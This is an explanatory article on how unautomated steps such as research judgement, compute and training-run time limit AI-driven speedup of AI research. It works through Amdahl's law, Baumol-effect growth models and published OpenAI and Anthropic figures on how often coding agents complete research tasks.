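# How unautomated steps limit the speedup of AI research

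## What is a bottleneck in AI research?

A bottleneck in AI research is a step or an input whose slowness limits how fast AI improves, however fast everything else becomes. Economists sometimes call it a "weak link". The idea has drawn more attention since AI systems began to do much of the work of improving AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that these systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them. But code is only part of research and development (R&D). Somebody still has to choose experiments, find chips to run them on, wait for the results and work out whether they are real. If those steps don't speed up, writing code ten times faster might bring better models only a little sooner. Some people think that AI will speed up these steps too, or find ways around them.

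### From an idea to a released model

The leading models are large neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by training rather than by programmers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make one. They collect and clean a huge amount of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the network learns general patterns from that data, a process that takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the network, for example by rewarding correct answers to maths problems. Developers then combine the model with other software, such as filters for harmful content, release it, and continue to update it.

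Research looks for ways to do all this better. Much of it aims at software progress: improvements in algorithms, data and methods that give better AI from the same hardware. The AI research pipeline is the chain of steps from choosing a research question to a better model, and nobody has an agreed list of those steps. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop of AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts, found too little research to support one. A detailed attempt is Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which sorts more than sixty tasks into six categories: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks trends in AI. O\*NET is a database of the tasks in about a thousand American jobs, and its entry for computer scientists is far too vague to show which tasks an AI system could take over.)

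A hypothetical example illustrates the six categories. Suppose a researcher suspects that training wastes computation on text the model already predicts well. Skipping that text might produce a better model with the same chips.

Her team has perhaps forty ideas and enough chips to test ten, so somebody has to decide whether this one should be among them. People in the field call skill at such choices "research taste". In the design phase, she decides what counts as mastered, which models to train with and without the rule, and at what sizes, because a trick that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Then she builds the code for the skipping rule, a dataset to try it on, and tests that would reveal any damage.

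Running the experiment means training the models, which ties up chips for days. Somebody has to watch for trouble and restore the run when a machine fails. Epoch AI put this work under "run", along with keeping the chip clusters healthy and the company's public service stable. The analysis begins when the results come in. If the model with the rule scores slightly higher, that could be luck, or the rule could have thrown out rare material that the tests don't cover. She checks, finds that the gain holds, and communicates it to colleagues, who object, ask for one more comparison, and eventually believe her.

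None of this has improved a released model yet. After the write-up, managers decide whether to pay for a larger test, and the cycle repeats until the rule is accepted into a core training run with many other changes. The model then goes through pre-training, post-training, safety tests and release. In *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how its own researchers use AI, OpenAI warns that a failure at any part of the process can constrain the entire loop. For example, if her rule were excellent but the code had a bug, the lab might well conclude that the rule doesn't work.

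### What it means to automate a step

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), an interview study with eight AI researchers and engineers, describes agents as systems that use a language model for reasoning and add features such as working memory or tools. In the example, the researcher could hand an agent most of the build phase. The agent would read the lab's existing code, write the skipping rule, run it, read the error messages and try again. She would then review the result.

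Automating a step is a matter of degree. Epoch AI rated each task on its list from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large chunks of the task while a person directs it closely and combines the pieces. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves the work. Epoch AI calls these ratings quite subjective. The gap between 4 and 5 may be larger than it looks, because a task at level 4 isn't finished until a person approves it.

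Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also distinguish between work that AI could take over and work that it has taken over. A company might keep employing human researchers even if AI could match them at equal cost, because new methods spread slowly or regulation hinders adoption.

A step speedup is how much faster a single step gets, while the overall speedup is how much faster AI progress as a whole becomes. The two can differ greatly. Suppose the skipping project took ten weeks, including three for writing code, and agents now write the code ten times as fast. The step speedup is ten, but the project still takes more than seven weeks.

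Finishing one project sooner does not necessarily speed up AI progress. If the next core training run starts in March regardless, finishing the project in January instead of February gains nothing. But the researcher could use the almost three weeks she saved to test variants she would never have bothered to code before, so the gain could also be larger than the time saved on one project suggests. OpenAI reports that its researchers contribute code faster and run more experiments, though its stock of chips grew over the same period. It adds that the overall pace of progress probably won't increase as much as coding speed and the number of experiments.

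### Three kinds of bottleneck

The skipping project can still be held up once code takes little effort to write. Chan and colleagues name four frictions that work against an AI-driven acceleration: diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take a long time. Diminishing returns would occur even if every step in the pipeline sped up equally, because researchers find the easy improvements early and later ones take more work. The other three frictions are bottlenecks, and they differ enough from one another to treat separately.

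Some tasks are slow because AI cannot yet do them well, so a person has to. People usually suggest research taste as an example. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), both optimists and sceptics distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two of the researchers instead argued that AI systems can already produce many ideas, and that the hard part is telling the good ones from the bad. If they are right, a lab whose agents produce 4,000 proposals instead of 40 would be slowed by the person who chooses among them. Better models could remove this kind of bottleneck.

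More labour does not directly supply more chips or data. The researcher's experiments need computing power (experimental compute), and so do the agents that help her (inference compute), so a lab that doubles its agents without buying chips has to take computing power from its experiments or other uses. In the same set of interviews, sixteen transcripts touched on possible constraints. Computing power came up as a limit in eleven interviews and data in five, although some of the researchers regarded computing power as an engineering challenge that more scaling could meet. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the strength of such a bottleneck depends on how far one input can replace another. For example, if better planning produces the same knowledge from half the experiments, a shortage of chips slows research less.

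Other bottlenecks are processes that take calendar time. Chan and colleagues' main example is the training run, which can take three months or more, even if a lab hires more people. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky raised a broader worry about science and technology in general. Even AI systems that could do everything human researchers do might have to wait for real-world experiments to finish, and they might lack regulatory clearance to run them.

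These kinds of bottleneck overlap. A training run takes months partly because the company has a limited number of chips, so some of the waiting is due to a chip shortage. The distinction is still useful because better agents directly affect only the tasks. They can reduce the need for chips or waiting by finding methods that need less of either, but discovering those methods is research that faces the same bottlenecks.

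Bottlenecks also move as tasks are automated. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with experiments that had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped the sessions. Researchers then spent their time on the work that remained. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and it expects those tasks to become the important bottlenecks.

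### The Baumol effect and its relatives

The Baumol effect, named after the American economist William Baumol, is economists' term for this drift of effort towards whatever fails to improve. *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol, 1967) divides the economy into activities where output per hour of work keeps rising, such as manufacturing, and activities where it rises only occasionally. Its extreme example of the second kind is a horn quintet. Five players performing a half-hour piece supply two and a half hours of labour in total, and audiences would not welcome a reduction.

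Meanwhile, factories make air conditioners with less and less labour, and factory wages rise. Musicians' pay eventually has to rise too, or they will leave for other work. Concerts therefore grow steadily more expensive relative to air conditioners. Baumol described two possible outcomes. People may buy less of the expensive thing, as they did with large stately houses. Or they may insist on the same mix of concerts and air conditioners, in which case a growing share of all workers has to move into activities where productivity grows slowly, and the growth of the whole economy falls towards zero.

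In AI research, code corresponds to Baumol's air conditioners, and judging which experiments to run might correspond to his quintet. As in Baumol's argument, much depends on whether a lab needs the slow step in fixed proportion to everything else or can get by with less of it. Baumol conceded that the mass media had produced close substitutes for live performance, with a spectacular gain in productivity. The equivalent for a lab would be a small experiment that predicts the result of a large one. Chan and colleagues consider it an open question how far small experiments can replace large ones. Baumol's model therefore shows how slow steps could limit AI research, but the size of the effect depends on facts about experiments that the model doesn't include.

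Two other ideas, Amdahl's law and the O-ring theory, often come up in the same debate. Amdahl's law is the rule that the part of a job that nobody speeds up limits the speed of the whole job. It goes back to the IBM computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued that data "housekeeping", which a computer has to do in sequence, would limit machines with many processors to five to seven times the sequential speed (Amdahl, 1967). *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models production in which every task must succeed for the product to have its full value. The theory is named after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*.

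### Why forecasts turn on bottlenecks

Forecasters who agree about what AI agents can do may still disagree enormously about how much those agents would speed up research, and much of that disagreement is about how much the slow steps limit progress. At the high end, *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes an imaginary company with 200,000 AI researchers, each as good as the best human and fifty times as fast. It estimates an overall speedup of about twenty times, enough to fit a year of progress into less than three weeks. Even this estimate is well below the fifty-fold speedup of each researcher.

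One argument for a large speedup starts by imagining a slower lab. If having far fewer and slower researchers would greatly slow a lab's progress, as most people suppose, then having far more and faster ones should greatly speed it up. Chan and colleagues reason similarly. The argument has some force, but adding researchers may not speed up research as much as losing them would slow it down. A restaurant would be in serious trouble if it lost nine of its ten cooks, but hiring ninety more may not let it serve ten times as many meals, because they would all share the same oven.

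On the sceptical side, *State of play of AI progress* calls it very unlikely that AI progress will go from double speed to a hundred times its normal speed within a few years, once the time needed to train the models counts as well. Another critic made the case through computing, with an essay under the title *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. (*AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI systems become superhuman programmers and go on to automate AI research.)

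How much bottlenecks limit the speedup determines whether AI companies get a useful boost to productivity or a software intelligence explosion, in which AI that improves AI software achieves years of advances in months or less with little or no new hardware. Chan and colleagues think the available evidence, though preliminary and mixed, is consistent with such an explosion, and warn that it would leave society far less time to adapt. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback from better AI to faster research is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself, but appears to be growing stronger.

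Karnofsky, who had argued that advanced AI could transform the world this century, called full automation the weakest point in that argument. AI that does 99 percent of the work of scientific progress might have far less effect than AI that does all of it, if the last one percent stays slow. He also thought that automating a fairly small set of activities, rather than the whole economy, could be enough.

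At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, people with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress towards very high automation or slower progress that levels off early. Each group started from its own assumptions about how AI research works, so better data may not bring them to agree. If a company announced that agents now do 95 percent of its research tasks, one group would conclude that automation was nearly complete, while the other would ask what the remaining five percent involved.

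## How does a slow step cap the speed of the whole?

Amdahl's law gives the simplest answer, and deriving it takes a few lines of arithmetic. Suppose a job takes one unit of time. Let f be the share of that time that goes to steps AI can speed up, and let s be the step speedup. The other steps still take 1 − f. The faster steps used to take f and now take f/s. Dividing the old time by the new time gives the overall speedup:

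overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose agents take over steps that fill 80 percent of a project's time and do them ten times as fast. Those steps shrink from 0.80 of the original time to 0.08, the other steps still take 0.20, and the total falls to 0.28, a speedup of about 3.6. Agents a hundred times as fast would raise the speedup to 4.8. If they took no time at all, the other steps would still take 0.20, so the speedup can't exceed 5. In general, the ceiling is 1/(1 − f), where 1 − f is the share of the original time taken by the steps agents don't do. In the skipping project, coding took three weeks out of ten, so agents that did only the coding could speed it up by a factor of at most about 1.4.

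The Gradient's essay *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* describes an economy that does only two things, writing think-pieces and constructing buildings. Speeding up writing alone by a factor of a hundred may only double the size of that economy. Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of just under two if each activity takes half of the work.

The fraction f is a share of time, not of tasks. If an agent handles nineteen of the twenty items on a researcher's list, but the twentieth takes half her week, f is only one half. It is also measured before the speedup. In the example where agents do their steps ten times faster, the slow steps' share of working time rises from 20 percent to about 71 percent, which is the Baumol effect within a single job.

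Amdahl's law also assumes that the lab wants to finish the same job sooner. The computer scientist John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with more processors tend to run bigger problems on them. Similarly, a lab that can produce code with little effort can test more variants. How much this helps depends on whether extra code can make up for a shortage of judgement or experiments, and Amdahl's law does not account for that.

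### Letting one task make up for another

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, the lab needs its tasks in fixed proportions, as a car needs one engine and four wheels, and extra wheels are useless. Between 0 and 1, the tasks are complements, and doing more of one raises total output only up to a limit. When σ is 1 or more, that limit disappears.

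Take many equally important tasks, and let x be the amount of each that gets done. The constant-elasticity formula combines them into a kind of average:

output = (average of x^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

As σ approaches 0, output approaches the smallest x. At σ = 0.5, output is the harmonic mean of the x values, which low values reduce sharply. For example, the harmonic mean of 1 and a million is just under 2.

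At first, every x equals 1, so output is also 1. AI then automates a share f of the tasks, and x becomes unlimited for those tasks. Since σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so x raised to that power falls to zero as x grows without limit. The automated tasks therefore add nothing to the average, and only the remaining share, 1 − f, counts. Output then depends on what happens to the people who used to do the automated tasks.

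If people whose tasks are automated cannot move to the remaining tasks, because good programmers may be poor judges of experiments, the amount of each remaining task done stays at 1. The ceiling on output is then (1 − f)^(−σ/(1−σ)). If they can move, and are as good at the remaining tasks as the people already doing them, each of those tasks gets 1/(1 − f) times as much labour. This multiplies output by a further 1/(1 − f), raising the ceiling to (1 − f)^(−1/(1−σ)).

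| Share of tasks that become free | σ = 0, people stay | σ = 0, people move | σ = 0.5, people stay | σ = 0.5, people move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 80% | 1 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 90% | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 1 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |

The two middle columns are identical, and both match Amdahl's ceiling. Amdahl's law describes a worker who goes through fixed steps in sequence and can spend any time saved on the remaining steps, so σ is 0 and labour moves between steps. But the same formula is also the harmonic mean of the steps' speeds, which is the result when σ is 0.5 and labour can't move. So citing Amdahl's law doesn't establish how strong the bottlenecks are unless one also specifies which workers can move to which steps.

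The high ceilings are also a long way off. When people divide their time between all the tasks as well as they can, a finite step speedup gives

overall speedup = ((1 − f) + f × s^(−(1−σ)))^(−1/(1−σ))

which is Amdahl's law again at σ = 0. With σ = 0.5 and 80 percent of the work automated, a tenfold step speedup gives 4.9 overall and a hundredfold one gives 12.8. Getting to 23, close to the ceiling of 25, takes agents that are ten thousand times as fast.

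### Why the last few percent matter most

Halving the share of work that people still do doubles Amdahl's ceiling on the speedup. Automating the first half of the work raises the ceiling from 1x to 2x, and going from 98 to 99 percent raises it from 50x to 100x. At 100 percent, only the speed of the agents limits the speedup. This arithmetic underlies Karnofsky's worry about AI that does 99 percent of scientific work.

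But automating those last tasks makes such a large difference only if the agents are already very fast. With agents ten times as fast as people, going from 90 to 99 percent automation raises the overall speedup from 5.3 to 9.2. With agents a thousand times as fast, the same change raises it from 9.9 to 91.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive. Jones concludes that large gains require machines to take over the vast majority of the weak links, the steps that hold back the rest.

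The length of that wait isn't fixed, because the automated share can change. A lab that has run out of easy tasks to automate has a strong incentive to work on the hard ones, or to rearrange its research so that it needs them less. Coey (2026) makes this point about economic models in general in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, arguing that firms face intense incentives to aim innovation at whichever task is the bottleneck. The ceiling for today's f therefore limits the lab only until f changes, though an incentive to automate a task doesn't make it easier to automate.

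### From producing goods to producing ideas

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) applies the same arithmetic to a whole economy. In its model, people do the tasks that nobody has automated, and capital, such as machines and software, does the rest. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1. If capital becomes unlimited, output per worker rises to the ceiling that applies when people can move between tasks, and stays there until somebody automates another task or some other technology improves.

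Aghion and colleagues give an example of an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. The human share of tasks shrinks towards zero, but growth settles at a steady rate instead of exploding. Workers in this economy still end up with around two thirds of all income, because the Baumol effect keeps the few human tasks expensive.

The same reasoning applies when the tasks are steps in producing ideas, and the three economists conclude that bottlenecks there can prevent explosive growth. Suppose agents take over a tenth of a lab's remaining human tasks every year. Amdahl's ceiling then rises by 11 percent a year, and the ceiling for σ = 0.5 with people who move rises by 23 percent. Over a decade that adds up to a lot, but the lab never sees a sudden jump. For such a jump, agents would have to take over the remaining tasks at an increasing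 rate, or finish them off altogether. (Whether progress could then run away also depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.)

Aghion and colleagues also mention that AI might slow growth or even end it if some steps of innovation need people. AI could make it easier to take an innovator's customers, which would discourage people from investing in innovation.

### How the ceiling differs between research fields

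In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025), one of the three economists above, later applied the task model to single research fields. (He is not the Jones who used matrices.) He asks how much faster a field would progress per dollar spent. The answer depends on the share of research tasks that AI performs, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks. He represents bottleneck strength with a parameter θ, usually set to −1, which corresponds to σ = 0.5.

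In this model, research managers can move money freely between people and machines. The ceiling therefore follows the same formula as when people can move between tasks, but with shares of spending instead of shares of tasks. Roughly two thirds of American R&D spending goes to labour and one third to everything else. If machines became infinitely good at what they already do, only the labour share would remain, and progress would speed up by a factor of (2/3)^−2, or 2.25. If AI also took over a quarter of the human tasks, half of the original spending would remain and the ceiling would be 4. If it took over 90 percent of them, the ceiling would be 225.

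These figures are generous because they assume that all equipment is infinitely productive, including the microscopes, the buildings and the electricity supply. Jones calculates that if AI accounts for only half of the non-labour tasks and people still do all the human ones, the ceiling drops from 2.25 to 1.44. The drop is much larger when AI does 90 percent of the human tasks. If half of the non-labour tasks then stay as slow as before, the formula gives about 18 instead of 225. For an AI lab, the equivalent of the microscope is the cluster of chips that runs its experiments.

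Jones then asks what would make progress ten times as fast, his threshold for "transformative" AI. With σ = 0.5, AI has to take over about half of the human research tasks before a tenfold acceleration is possible, however intelligent it is. If AI takes over 60 percent of the tasks, the machines also have to become about a hundred times as productive as they are now. At 80 percent, ten times is enough. AI that does most tasks passably can therefore speed up research more than AI that does only a few tasks extremely well.

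All of this depends on how strong the bottlenecks are. Jones relies partly on an earlier study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found bottlenecks in every one, with a median θ of about −1. But that study compared teams with different people, not labs with different machines. It is good evidence that weaker members hold a team back, but weaker evidence about how much a slow step would hold back a lab full of agents, where the work divides up differently.

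He also argues from experience. Inverting one large matrix by hand would take him a lifetime, and his computer does it in a minute, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much. This suggests that speeding up one task has limited value, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen if most of the tasks sped up together.

Jones expects fields to differ widely. In pure mathematics or software design, thinking is nearly all of the work, so very capable AI could multiply progress enormously. In drug development or particle physics, experiments are a large part of the work, so the gain may be modest. AI research is hard to place on this scale because it produces software, but researchers test their ideas in slow training runs. Jones suggests measuring the bottlenecks directly by dividing a research project into small tasks that can be graded, varying how much of each gets done, and observing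 how the result changes.

He also warns of a "double bottleneck", in which the whole economy still depends on the slower fields even if others advance quickly.

### Jones and Tonetti's slow explosion

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Tonetti apply a model of this kind to American historical data. They set σ at 0.3. Most studies of how far capital can replace labour find values below 1, and one review of them puts the average at about 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also point to computers, whose share of business income rose to about 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, although computing power has grown enormously. We would expect this if computing were a poor substitute for everything else.

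Jones and Tonetti also needed to know how many tasks machines had taken over in the past, which no statistics office records. So they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far each one was automated at various dates. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. The January 2026 draft calls this measurement the key "weak link" in its results. On the main estimate, machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's, but that minimum falls to 0.1 if the true rate of automation is half of what ChatGPT reported.

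Before simulating the future, they calculate the effect of AI making some tasks free today. Software is about 2 percent of GDP, and with σ = 0.3, unlimited free software would raise GDP by less than 1 percent. Work that people could do remotely at a computer might account for a third of GDP, and making all of it free and unlimited would raise GDP by less than a fifth. A later article by Charles Jones, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), gives a gain of 19 percent if AI replaces half of all inputs, which matches the formula at σ = 0.2.

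These gains look tiny partly because the calculation leaves the rest of the economy as it was, so the office workers whose jobs AI has taken don't move to other work. If the resources they represent could move to the remaining work without loss, free cognitive work would raise GDP by about 78 percent at the same σ. That figure is too optimistic for the whole economy, since few accountants could quickly become electricians, but a company moving researchers from writing code to checking results might get closer to it.

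In Jones and Tonetti's full simulation, automation continues in both research and production. New ideas improve the machines, which take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. In one of the two versions, machines keep improving at the pace seen across private business. Growth rises only from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are only 13 percent higher than on the old trend. For the next 75 years, it makes no visible difference whether machines eventually take over the last few tasks.

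In the other version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 (a sign that the model has broken down, but also that growth is explosive). If 3 percent of tasks always need a person, growth never explodes and eventually falls back to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti put at half a percent a year.

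The exact figures deserve little weight because they have changed. In January, the slower scenario showed output 19 percent above trend by 2060, rather than 13 percent. By May, slides by Charles Jones showed growth reaching 13 percent in the faster scenario.

### Does the past apply to AI, or to a laboratory?

Coey, responding to the January draft, doubts that the model describes AI at all. It has a single stock of ideas that improves every task, so better AI cannot lead specifically to better AI. It also assigns each task to either a person or a machine, whereas in practice a machine often helps a person do the slow task faster. He also suggests adding digital workers, a kind of labour that firms could increase by investing in it. Because slow-growing human labour limits growth in the model, this could change the results a lot. He hasn't built the alternative model, and admits that suggesting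 extensions is vastly easier than building them.

In July 2026 the blog Bayesian Investor objected more directly that the history of automation may be a poor guide to how fast general-purpose AI takes over new tasks. Past machines each did one thing, and people had to invent another for the next task. AI systems carry what they learn from one task to the next, and the data Jones and Tonetti use end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of this. The blogger expects robots to do general labour about as well as a typical person by around 2030, and the economy to grow at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Progress on benchmarks of computer work supports part of this, but the extension to physical work is mostly the blogger's own forecast. However, a lab that improves software needs less physical work than the economy as a whole does.

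This critic can accept most of the model and still reject its slower forecast. In the version where the human share of tasks approaches zero but never reaches it, machines initially automate 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year in one scenario and 4 percent in the other. Growth eventually levels off in the first and explodes in the second. If AI automates tasks faster than the computer industry did, the explosion comes sooner, even with σ well below 1.

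An estimate of σ from the wider economy may also not apply to AI research. A value of 0.3 summarises how poorly machines have replaced workers across farms, factories and shops, and the steps of AI research may be easier or harder to substitute for one another. Substitution also depends on how much time a lab has. This week it has to finish the projects it has started, but over a year it can choose projects that need less of whatever is scarce. A lab therefore needs its own estimates, especially of how far researchers can replace computing power.

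An error in σ could matter much more if agents are very fast. If agents do 80 percent of tasks instantly and people can move to the remaining tasks, the overall speedup is capped at 10 when σ = 0.3 and at more than 200 when σ = 0.7. If agents are only ten times as fast as people, the speedups are 4.3 and 5.5.

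## Which research steps do AI agents complete, and which do they leave to people?

Amdahl's ceiling depends on f, the share of research time that goes to steps agents can take over. Nobody has measured f directly, but OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on what their researchers hand to agents and how often the agents succeed. Anthropic has also tested agents on a whole research project. The figures on everyday work cover thousands of real tasks, but AI models did much of the grading. The project had a clearer score, though it is a single case.

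### How often agents finish a task

For its September account, OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that judged whether a coding agent had done what a researcher asked. OpenAI grouped the tasks by its estimate of how long each would take a person, and left out those with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group.

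In November OpenAI published stricter estimates, which count a task as a success only if the agent finished it without human intervention:

| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), which also gives success rates for two particular kinds of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. That is low for coding, which many people regard as the part of research that AI does best. One possible reason is that serving code has to run fast and reliably inside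 a large existing system, while monitoring mostly means noticing that something looks wrong.

Suppose a researcher has ten tasks that would each take her three hours. With a 46 percent success rate, agents finish 4.6 of them on average, which leaves her about 16 hours of work instead of 30. If she also spends half an hour checking each of the ten attempts, the total is about 21 hours, a speedup of 1.4. At March's success rate, the speedup would be less than 1.1. This calculation is pessimistic, because a failed attempt often leaves something she can use, and one correction might have made it succeed.

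Agents fail more often on longer tasks, but the drop in success is smaller than it would be if they had the same chance of going wrong in every hour of work. In that case, doubling a task's length would square the success rate, so 46 percent at about three hours would imply about 21 percent at six. OpenAI's figure for six hours is 35 percent. Probably some tasks are hard for agents at any length and others are easy even when they're long. Researchers may also be more selective about which long tasks they give to agents.

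Researchers' choices about what to delegate affect all of these numbers. OpenAI cautions that those choices may have changed, so the rise since March could come partly from better delegation. If a lab gave its agents only monitoring and serving-code tasks, in equal numbers, the agents would succeed 52 percent of the time at the rates above. If its researchers then sent three monitoring tasks for every serving-code task, the same agents would succeed about 66 percent of the time. Changes in delegation could also lower the success rate, since people who trust their agents may give them harder work. OpenAI found that its researchers delegated longer and higher-level tasks more often as the year went on.

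A success rate also leaves out every task that nobody delegated, so 46 percent is not an estimate of f. If the researcher never asks an agent to choose among her team's forty ideas, that choice doesn't count as a failure. OpenAI also uses "researcher" for anybody in its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, and their work may be easier or harder to delegate than a scientist's.

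Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports a higher success rate, on a different scale, for sessions in which staff used the company's model, Claude, as a coding agent. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude's success rate reached 76 percent in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions and counted one as a success if the agent clearly did the job without needing corrections.

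In one of these sessions, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude the problem with little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally have taken two to three days.

The two companies sort tasks differently, one by how open-ended they are and the other by how long they take, so the 76 percent figure doesn't show that Anthropic's agents are twice as good as OpenAI's. Debugging may also suit agents unusually well. The cause of a crash can be very hard to find, but a fix is easy to confirm because the jobs stop crashing.

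### How much of the work agents lead

In September 2026 Anthropic tried to rate its AI research work as a whole, including the parts people keep for themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the result as one of three measures that would let the public follow what happens inside AI companies. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude rated the findings on Epoch AI's 0-to-5 scale.

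The share of work at level 4, where AI does most of a task from a high-level request and a person supervises, rose from below 1 percent in February to 26 percent by August. None of the work had reached level 5, full automation. More than 90 percent was at or above the level that Anthropic calls collaboration, so roughly two thirds was at that level, with people still directing AI closely.

According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the index weights tasks by the human working time they take. This makes it the closest thing yet to a published value of f. If the 26 percent took no time and nothing else sped up, Amdahl's law would cap the overall speedup at 1.35 times. The real speedup could be larger, because AI also saves time on work that people direct closely, or smaller, because people have to supervise the 26 percent.

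The jump from 1 percent to 26 percent probably makes the underlying change look more sudden than it was, because the index counts tasks above a threshold. When many tasks are just below the threshold, a small improvement in each can raise the index a lot. The ratings may also be biased, since Claude is rating how much of the work Claude does. Consistently generous ratings would inflate every month's figure, but they would not by themselves produce such a steep rise.

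People still make most of the decisions. OpenAI sorted the text its coding agents produced into Epoch AI's six categories of research work. In January most of it was research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of the text. This measure understates planning, because deciding to abandon a project may take one sentence, while the project's code may take thousands of lines. But OpenAI also says that people set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

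Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 coding sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Most of these users were probably not AI researchers, so the study shows how people in general divide work with an agent. It also found that Claude did more work per instruction when the person knew the subject better. Expert judgement could therefore become more valuable as agents improve, until agents no longer need it.

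One person can now direct a lot of agent work. Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer total hours than its researchers worked. By October, they averaged 5.7 eight-hour workdays of running time per researcher per day, and The Rundown AI reports that more than two thirds of researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once. Running time doesn't measure how much of the output was good. A researcher with four agents has to divide her attention among them, and if each needs a decision every few minutes, a fifth may add very little.

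### What happens when agents run a whole project

Agents are very good at improving a metric that someone else has chosen. With each model release, Anthropic gives the new model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to speed it up as much as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

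That task is mostly engineering. In another project, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared their findings and tried again. Anthropic scored the results by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of that gap in around a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing.

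Those 800 hours are perhaps ten times what two people work in a week, so the agents won partly by trying more. The winning method also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic releases. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment themselves. If a lab can turn a research question into a score, it may be able to hand agents most of the steps from design to analysis.

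Many research questions don't come with a score, and public tests provide little evidence of how well AI handles them. In the CORE-Bench benchmark, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark fifteen months later. But somebody else had already come up with the idea, run the experiment and decided the result was worth publishing.

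In everyday work, an agent may complete every step except the last decision. The Rundown AI retells a case from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. The decision may have taken the engineer a minute, but the fix had to wait until the engineer got to the question.

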